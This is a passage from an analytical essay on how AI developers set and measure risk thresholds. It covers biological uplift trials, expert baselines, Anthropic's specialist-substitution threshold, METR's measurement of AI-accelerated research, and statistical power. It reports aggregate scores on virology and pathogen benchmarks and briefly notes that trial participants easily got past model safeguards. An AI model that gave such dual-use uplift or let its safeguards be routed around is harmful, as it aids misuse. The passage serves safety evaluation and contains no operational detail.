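Anthropic also asked for ratings of how feasible the scenarios were, but gave these less weight. Experts can already construct credible scenarios without a model, so a feasible scenario is little evidence of what the model added. Giving the ratings less weight is a sensible response to this ceiling effect, but it leaves the conclusion dependent on the experts' own opinions of how much the model helped them.

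Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background did less well than the specialists using the same model. In Anthropic's scenario exercise, none of the ten biologists produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while the specialists consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview multiplies abilities people already have. The evidence fits that view, but because no group of specialists worked without the model, it is also possible that they would have done nearly as well alone.

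In the separate trial on writing a virology protocol, biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, while the model alone averaged 4.0 over five runs. The numbers are too small to show that people made the protocols worse, but the biologists don't seem to have added much.

Several specialists thought that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) supports this caution, reporting that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while those who didn't carried the mistakes forward. A novice may therefore gain less than an expert despite feeling more helped.

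Expert opinion also varies widely. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 considered its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it a score of 0.

Anthropic measured time saved for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the results. Teams had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, Mythos 5.2 reduced the time needed roughly sevenfold.

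The 15 days is only an estimate, like the figures for Mythos 5. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in the time without Mythos 5.2, but it is unclear whether they were imagining using a search engine or last year's Claude instead. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a model can save experts a lot of time on a plan that probably wouldn't work.

### The Scale and SecureBio study

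*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports results for unaided novices, novices with AI, experts and models alone, so readers can see how measuring uplift over unaided novices differs from comparing against experts. Researchers from the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley used eight benchmarks, and all the work took place on computers ("in silico").

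The study had two groups of novices. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered about 200 questions from six benchmarks over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with STEM backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding and planning tasks. Each typically did one task, either with or without AI.

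Participants had up to an hour and a half for most questions and 13 hours for the longest task. Without AI, they could search the web but had to avoid AI-written search summaries. With AI, they could use several models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Nearly 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

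Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On a similar test about practical work with human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it.

The main reported result is that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. That is still a large improvement, but multiplying 5% by 4.16 would wrongly give 21%.

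The novices without AI also scored close to chance. Each question on the virology test lists several statements, and a person must identify every true one. Random guessing would succeed 1 time in 16 with four statements and 1 time in 32 with five. The novices' score of 5.1% is about what guessing would produce on the shortest questions, so any ratio based on it is fragile. The absolute gain of more than 22 percentage points is a safer summary.

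The exception among the eight benchmarks was a long planning task in virology. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, which the researchers considered statistically similar. They think they removed most of AI's advantage by giving every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, adding one document to the comparison group's resources was enough to eliminate the uplift. However, the test was flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

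#### Comparisons with experts and with models alone

Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on the human pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% compared with the novices' 25.3%.

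Novices could spend 90 minutes on a question, while experts spent 15 to 30. The extra time alone doesn't explain how well novices with AI did, because those without AI had the same 90 minutes and still did very badly. But the experts might well have done better with another hour, and the AI-assisted novices' 5.5-point lead in virology is small enough that this could have reversed it.

Models alone often did better than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a broader set of questions about biological research, models alone scored 60.5%, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. The novices apparently rejected or altered some of the good answers they received. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

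On Humanity's Last Exam, however, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored higher than the best model alone (27.8% versus 21.1%). The researchers suggest that conversation between a person and a model helps on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found the questions posted in full online, so this result is weak evidence for that explanation.

Measured uplift could therefore rise even if models stopped improving, as people learn when to trust them. The models in this study were from 2025 or earlier, and the models and their users have probably improved since. Scale Labs acknowledges in its summary that the study can't show whether better answers lead to better laboratory work. In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI models from the same period gave no clear advantage.

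### What an expert score depends on

The best-known expert baseline comes from the Virology Capabilities Test. Chan and colleagues report that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise and that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in 2026. Anthropic treats any score of at least 22.1% as notable.

A score of 22.1% sounds poor for a specialist, but the scoring rule explains much of it. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is

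$$0.74^5 \approx 22\%$$

A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would score about 59%. So the gap between the virologists and Mythos 5.1 could come from 74% versus 90% accuracy on individual statements. Real questions vary in length and their statements aren't independent, but partial credit would still bring the experts' scores much closer to the model's.

The average also doesn't show how well the best experts did. The leading model in the original study beat 94% of the virologists, so a few did at least as well as the model. To judge whether a model can replace a top specialist, a developer should compare it with those few. The average is more relevant to whether it can replace an ordinary colleague.

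The expert baseline also depends on the choice of questions. Virologists answering outside their specialities would presumably have scored lower, making the baseline easier to beat. The experts in the Scale and SecureBio study could use any resource except AI and colleagues. That makes for a clean comparison, but an expert with a difficult problem at work would often ask a colleague, and by now probably a chatbot too.

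Money and effort are harder to equalise. Anthropic uses a biological design task with a human standard set by 57 people from the leading edge of the US labour market. *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that people could spend two to three hours on the task, at a typical wage of $150 to $250 an hour, while the model had two hours of computing tools and a text allowance worth about $50. The review estimates that people received 2 to 10 times the resources and recommends giving the model more. With a larger budget, the model might have passed the human standard it seemed to miss.

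Small technical choices can also reorder models. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but a rule that depended on a three-point margin would still have produced a different result after the update.

Even a carefully measured expert score can't replace a control group, because it is neither of the two success rates that uplift compares. The molecular biology test in the Scale and SecureBio study is a good example:

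| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Models alone | 49.2% |
| Experts without AI | 32.5% |
| Novices with AI | 25.3% |

The models on their own comfortably outscored the expert baseline, but novices using them fell short of it. Those novices still outscored novices without AI, so there was uplift whichever score one compares with the expert baseline. A developer could use this one test to argue either that a model had reached a threshold or that it hadn't.

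The baseline is still useful as a warning. Anthropic uses the scores roughly this way, as one reason to treat a model as possibly able to help novices with known weapons.

### Anthropic's specialist-substitution threshold

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons combines an expert reference with an uplift test. In early 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

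This wording caused problems almost immediately. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, that model and many others already gave such teams significant help just by making them more productive. Anthropic meant a much larger change, like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text.

It did so in version 3.3 of its policy, in May 2026, and the wording remains in version 3.4. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model to go from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

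Footnotes set the 2023 baseline and describe a team that might have millions of dollars and support from recent doctoral graduates of leading international programmes. They give hundreds as an example of a small number of specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Let T be the team, S the specialist, M the new model and B the resources of 2023, including that year's AI models. In simplified form, the model reaches the threshold if

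$$P(\text{success} \mid T, B+M) \gtrsim P(\text{success} \mid T+S, B)$$

and if the team would be unlikely to succeed with B alone. The specialist's contribution determines how much uplift is enough. This is more informative than an adjective such as "significant", because people can at least argue about what a leading specialist would add. The fixed date also prevents risk creep.

The revision narrowed the threshold by excluding gains in a team's productivity, however much time the model saves. It also widened the threshold to include harm on the scale of COVID-19, where previously the harm had to be far worse.

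In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise, and leaves out other ways it could help. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of success at each of five steps, and a model raises each chance to 75%. The team's overall chance triples, from about 8% to 24%, although the model hasn't replaced a leading specialist at any step. The wording also largely excludes state programmes that already employ the specialists, even though a small gain could matter a great deal there.

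ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic describes the change as a clarification of what it had always intended. The Mythos Preview system card supports this, since Anthropic was already using the higher standard a month before it changed the text. But Anthropic also rewrote the threshold after acknowledging that its models met the literal wording.

#### How could anyone test for substitution?

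A direct test would compare teams that have the model but no specialist with teams that have a specialist but only the tools of 2023. Nobody has run one. Developers can't ask people to build a weapon, and it would be hard to recruit enough of the few hundred specialists.

Anthropic came closest to testing the effect of expertise with a defensive exercise for Mythos 5.1. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The biologists on two teams specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which reports were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

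Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This is limited evidence for substitution, because all five teams had the model. The exercise shows only that specialists added little once everyone was using it. Specialists without the model might have done much worse than the generalists or somewhat better. The plant specialists were also probably less exceptional than the people Anthropic has in mind, and five teams is a very small sample.

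Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold. It cited the model's weak original ideas, its poor strategic judgement and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. The last weakness matters here because a team would still need a specialist to check the model's work. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 later in September, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

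Anthropic also decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what higher result would have changed the decision. Anthropic had partly answered this for Mythos Preview, saying it would have seen a meaningful signal if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given the top rating for uplift. That rule is easy to apply, but it counts opinions about what a world-leading expert could provide, and most of the raters are probably not among the few hundred themselves.

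Decisions about whether a model has reached a threshold have affected safeguards less than one might expect. Anthropic has restricted access to some dual-use biological research abilities in Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, although it treats none of these models as having reached the threshold for novel weapons.

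## What baseline is used for AI that speeds up AI research?

A model that speeds up AI research helps the developer's own researchers. If models then start improving much faster than before, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has safeguards ready for them. Developers can't run the same company both with and without AI to measure the speedup, so they use the past as a baseline, either how much their researchers used to get done or how fast their models used to improve.

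### OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions

OpenAI uses both kinds of comparison. A model reaches High if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. It reaches Critical if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. A superhuman research-scientist agent would also count as Critical, whatever the pace. High requires only stronger security, while Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

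The fixed 2024 baseline already includes some AI use. ChatGPT had been out for more than a year by 2024, and OpenAI's researchers presumably used their own models. The hypothetical assistant is also hard to measure against, because a good research engineer might help some researchers much more than others.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also reached through "dramatic acceleration", where Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The baselines are the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, both without significant AI contributions to research. Automation, rather than hiring or extra computing power, must also plausibly explain a substantial part of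 the doubling.

The past rate is known, but it can be out of date. A company that has since acquired far more computing power should progress faster even if AI does none of the research. The expected rate can account for this, but it is a guess. Progress has to be double both rates, so the threshold is twice whichever is higher.

Version 3.0 of the policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic replaced the phrase in April 2026 because readers could misread it as doubling researchers' productivity. The new baseline uses a condition instead of dates, so somebody has to decide which years were free of significant AI help.

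### From 9-fold to 81-fold

In Anthropic's example, computing power grows 3-fold in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. The gains multiply, so the result is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. If computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. That progress depends on computing power as well as labour, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

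Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through this with a simple economic model. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. The model treats labour and experiments as equally important, so with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments,

$$\text{speed-up of algorithmic progress} = \sqrt{\text{speed-up of labour}}$$

Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which would take about 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises her estimate to perhaps 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

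The same model shows how little a doubling of productivity would do:

| Change from a normal year | Combined gain in a year | Pace compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9-fold | 1 |
| Researchers twice as productive | about 14-fold | 1.2 |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| Algorithms improve three times as fast | 81-fold | 2 |
| Everything five times as fast, as in OpenAI's Critical threshold | about 59,000-fold | 5 |

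The square root is an assumption, and the second row would change if experiments mattered less. But as long as computing power contributes to progress and AI doesn't increase it, researchers have to become more than twice as productive to double the pace. A company could truthfully report that AI had doubled every researcher's output and still be far from Anthropic's threshold.

### Developers who won't work without AI

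A randomised trial is the obvious way to measure productivity, and METR has run two with experienced open-source developers. They are not AI researchers, but much of AI research is programming. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they believed AI was making them faster.

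The second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but the intervals around both estimates included a slowdown of up to 9%. In February 2026, METR (2026) called the results an unreliable signal, mainly because the comparison without AI was deteriorating.

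More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI.

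A few missing tasks can spoil the estimate. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9.5 with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total for all ten from 110 hours to 87.5, a saving of about 20%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial finds a saving of only 5%.

The developers whose unaided work would be most informative don't join these trials, whereas the concern in biology trials was that people in the control group might secretly use AI. METR has suggested shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would make it harder for developers to hold back tasks, but would probably deter even more of them from joining.

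Measuring time is also a problem because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent did a task, which made the hours they recorded for that task unreliable.

### Code counts and staff surveys

A company without a control group can compare its output with old records. Anthropic reported merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried several economic models and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

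Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps them, but then each person has to imagine the baseline. METR (2026) tried to improve on this by surveying people about speed and value separately. If someone finishes a task ten times faster with AI but would not have done it otherwise, the gain in speed overstates the gain in useful work.

Anthropic's surveys have drawn criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the company seemed to claim a fourfold gain without making clear what it meant or how it had run the survey. In May, METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

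By October, Anthropic staff were reporting in informal Slack polls, using emoji reactions, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra points out that it is close to the tenfold gain in labour that her model requires, but METR's first trial found that developers could be wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

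### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the baseline as "a year earlier", which is a different baseline and would give a different ratio if progress had already been speeding up.

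The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the reference period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

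The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR offered for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

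METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. That could still satisfy Anthropic's definition, which requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

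Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR told readers where the redactions mattered, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The published index is therefore only part of the case for "about twice", and probably not the strongest part.

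### Was the reference period free of AI help?

METR's reference period ended in October 2025, when many programmers were already using AI agents. The following month, Anthropic published survey results in which heavy users of its coding tools reported a median twofold productivity gain, according to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. METR's first trial suggests the opposite, at least for early 2025. AI probably contributed little in 2024 and somewhat more by the end of the period, but nobody has measured how much.

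Even a small contribution matters when the estimate is so close to 2. If AI raised the average pace in the reference period by a factor h, the comparison with a period free of AI help is

$$\text{true acceleration} = 1.9 \times h$$

If AI had made progress 5% faster during the reference period (an h of about 1.05), correcting for this would raise the measured 1.9 to about 2, a doubling.

The 1.9 figure may also be too high, because Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended rate, while METR compared recent progress with a period that included a relatively slow stretch. If the index rose by an average of 10 points a year in that period, by 13 a year in its fastest stretch and by 19 a year since, the acceleration would be 1.9 relative to the average but about 1.5 relative to the fastest stretch.

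The difference between the average and the fastest rate could be large. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's reference period includes both kinds. A baseline that starts with reasoning models would probably show faster progress, but it would also cover the months when AI was helping most with research.

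Using an earlier period as the baseline would remove most of the AI help, but it would compare today's models with ones built by older methods. Anthropic could instead estimate AI's contribution and subtract it, though its staff disagree about how large that contribution is even today. Either choice could change whether the result crosses the threshold.

Using the previous year as the baseline each time would be worse, because it would allow risk creep. If the pace of progress rose by half in each of two years, it would reach 2.25 times its original level without ever doubling from one year to the next. Anthropic's condition about AI contributions prevents this, provided that the company doesn't gradually relax what it counts as significant.

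### A threshold met on expectation

In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

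Anthropic then changed its position quickly. In an amended prospectus for its share offering, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it filed another amendment stating that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerned a single model and the filing concerned the company's future pace.

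Four days before the filing, Cotra had gone further, concluding from METR's report and the policy's wording that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her disagreement with Anthropic is about the evidence, since the policy requires the same precautions for an expected doubling as for an observed one. These precautions include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats.

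Acting on expectations lets a company respond sooner. A trend takes months to measure, and by the time a doubling is clear, the company may have trained another generation of models. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, while the public has only the company's conclusion. And when Anthropic compares the pace it expects with the pace it would have expected without AI, both numbers are forecasts.

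## Can similar thresholds give different verdicts on the same model?

Similar thresholds can give opposite verdicts even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose 2% of novices complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 5% with today's internet, 9% with a company's previous model and 12% with its new one, while experts with today's internet succeed 40% of the time.

| New model (12%) compared with | Success rate there | Difference | Ratio |
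|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with the tools of 2021 | 2% | +10 points | 6 |
| Novices with today's internet | 5% | +7 points | 2.4 |
| Novices with the previous model | 9% | +3 points | 1.33 |
| Experts with today's internet | 40% | −28 points | 0.3 |

A developer whose threshold uses a 2021 baseline would report that the model makes novices six times as likely to succeed. A developer that compares it with the previous model would report an increase of a third. Someone who compares assisted novices with experts could also correctly report that they reach 30% of the expert level.

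Vaccaro and colleagues gave a ratio of 5 as an example cut-off, Anthropic has used a ratio of 2, and Amazon uses a tenth of the scale, or 10 points here. The fourth cut-off, 5 points, is invented for this example.

| Cut-off | Against 2021 tools | Against today's internet | Against the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 times | Over | Under | Under |
| At least 2 times | Over | Over | Under |
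| At least 10 points | Over | Under | Under |
| At least 5 points | Over | Over | Under |

The model exceeds every cut-off when compared with the 2021 baseline, but none when compared with its predecessor. The verdict depends on the rule when the baseline is today's internet. The model would fall below the expert-based threshold even if novices had to reach only half the expert level.

The thresholds sometimes agree. If the new model raised novices to 45%, it would exceed every cut-off against every baseline, and the novices would outscore the experts. The thresholds disagree mostly on models of middling strength, but those are the models for which a developer most needs a clear verdict.

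### Ratios, differences and absolute risk

Two developers can share a baseline and still disagree because one measures uplift as a ratio and the other as a difference in percentage points. Suppose the same model also raises novices' success on an easier task from 30% to 45%, a gain of 15 points and a ratio of 1.5. A developer with a doubling rule would flag only the first task, where the ratio is 2.4, while a developer with a 10-point rule would flag only the second.

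Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should express added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase does far more harm when the cause of death is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. If a country had 100,000 heart attack deaths and 20 shark attack deaths a year, a 5% rise would mean 5,000 more deaths from heart attacks but only one more from shark attacks.

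The same argument applies to misuse, where a 7-point gain adds far more successes for a common fraud than for a rarely attempted attack. But risk also depends on severity, so the attack could still be the larger risk if each success killed thousands of people. A difference in success rates is closer to what Koessler and colleagues want than a ratio is, but it still isn't a measure of absolute risk.

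An absolute figure also needs a scope and a time period. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. The US aerospace industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards, then switched to one limit of about 100 in a million for all three together. The new number is about three times as high, but the overall strictness barely changed. Two AI developers with the same number could wrongly conclude that their limits match when one covers a single kind of attack and the other covers all of them.

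Absolute differences taken straight from a trial can mislead, because trial tasks are usually much easier than the real thing. Suppose a novice's real chance of success without the model is 1 in 10,000. If the ratio of 2.4 carried over from the trial, the model would add 0.014 percentage points, rather than the 7 measured in the trial. So it may make sense to measure the ratio in a trial and multiply it by a separate estimate of the real baseline, which gives the absolute increase that Koessler and colleagues ask for. Assuming that the ratio carries over is a big assumption, since ratios also change with difficulty, but assuming that the 7 points carry over is worse.

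Koessler and colleagues insist that somebody define the baseline clearly, but they don't settle which baseline to subtract. They ask whether it should include current AI systems and, if so, the company's own or only its competitors'. They also warn against counting systems that competitors are expected to release, because each company might then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

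### The word "significant"

"Significant" is an especially awkward word for a threshold because it also has a technical meaning. A result can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, and still be tiny. In a safety framework the word presumably means "large enough to matter", and statistics can't determine how large that is.

Anthropic set numerical cut-offs for uplift in the Claude Opus 4 planning trial. Its threat analysis indicated that a ratio of at least 5 between the scores with and without the model, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. The control group then scored 25% on average, so no model could have reached a ratio of 5. Even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4. If raw uplift means the difference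 between the two scores, reaching 0.8 would have required an impossible score of 105%. The upper cut-offs may still have been reasonable when Anthropic chose them, before the control group's score was known.

A score of 70% would still have reached the lower cut-off. The group with Opus 4 scored 63%, for a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic considered this close enough to 2.8 that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards on the model.

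About six months later, Anthropic decided that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal in its trial of Claude Opus 4.5. The invented model's ratio of 2.4 would have been acceptable by the first standard and a warning by the second. The two trials used different tasks, which may have justified the change. But the policy used the phrase "significantly help" throughout, and nobody could have worked out either number from it.

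### "No significant difference" is not "below the threshold"

Even with an agreed baseline and cut-off, developers can reach different verdicts because one ran a bigger trial. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In the invented example, the number of people needed to reach this depends heavily on the baseline:

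| Baseline | True success rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% and 12% | about 100 |
| Today's internet | 5% and 12% | about 250 |
| Previous model | 9% and 12% | about 1,640 |

Suppose a developer compares the model with today's internet in a trial with 100 people in each group, which is larger than most uplift trials. Five succeed without the model and 12 with it, matching the true rates. The 95% confidence interval is about −1 to +15 points for the difference and about 0.9 to 6.6 for the ratio. The result isn't statistically significant, and is compatible both with a model that has no effect and with one that makes success six times as likely. A trial of this size would detect the real gain only about 43% of the time.

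Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. Repeating a small trial doesn't necessarily help. *Replication of null results* describes a cancer study and its replication that both estimated a large effect but found it non-significant. Their samples were so small that the two results together were inconclusive. The same caution applies to the two null results of 2024 on AI and biology.

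A stricter significance level makes this problem worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. This is sensible for a scientific literature in which many findings don't replicate, but in the example it would reduce the trial's power from 43% to about 15%. A false alarm leads a developer to add some unnecessary safeguards, while a missed danger could do far more harm, so a rule that treats "not significant" as "safe" wrongly puts the burden of proof on showing danger rather than safety.

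To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to reverse the test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends that researchers making this kind of claim choose a margin before seeing the data, preferably with a practical reason for it, and then check whether the confidence interval lies within it. For uplift, only the upper end of the interval matters, so if the cut-off is 10 points, the upper end has to be below 10.

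Medicine already uses this kind of threshold to test whether a gentler treatment is good enough. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The researchers would accept the gentler treatment only if the upper limit of a 90% confidence interval for the difference was below 8 points. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the treatment passed.

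Here is the invented model again, with a cut-off of 10 points and the same success rates in three sizes of trial:

| People in each group | Successes without / with the model | Difference and 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Shown to be below 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 / 12 | 7 points (−1 to 15) | No | No |
| 300 | 15 / 36 | 7 points (2.6 to 11.6) | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 50 / 120 | 7 points (4.6 to 9.5) | Yes | Yes |

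The largest trial finds a significant difference but also shows that the model is below the threshold, while the smallest finds no significant difference and can't show that the model is below it. A developer that reported only significance would call the model dangerous based on the largest trial, which is the best evidence, and safe based on the smallest, which is the weakest.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) provides a real example of the first combination. It tested whether putting models inside different kinds of agent software changed their scores on safety benchmarks. For one kind, the change was statistically significant but reliably smaller than 2 points, which the researchers had chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. They also caution that a 2-point change means something different when a model starts from 98% rather than 70%.

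The verdict from Active Site's laboratory trial depends on whether the threshold is set as a ratio or a difference. The interval that Hong and colleagues gave for the ratio doesn't exclude a doubling, but the interval for the difference, calculated from the same data, runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial therefore showed that the models were below a 10-point threshold, but not that they were below a 5-point threshold or a doubling threshold. This is partly because so few novices succeeded, since doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points.

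The small planning trials are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% in its Opus 4 trial, with 8 to 10 people in each group. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the reading that makes the results most precise, the 95% interval for the ratio of 2.53 is roughly 1.7 to 3.7, which includes the cut-off of 2.8. Anthropic was therefore statistically right not to treat 2.53 as safely below the cut-off, whether or not it did this calculation.

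The Los Alamos pilot's report, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, says that there is no objective way to determine an optimal study size, but that this doesn't make small studies sufficient. A numerical cut-off would partly solve the problem of choosing a size, because researchers could calculate how many participants they need to tell which side of it a model is on.

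### Amazon's trial

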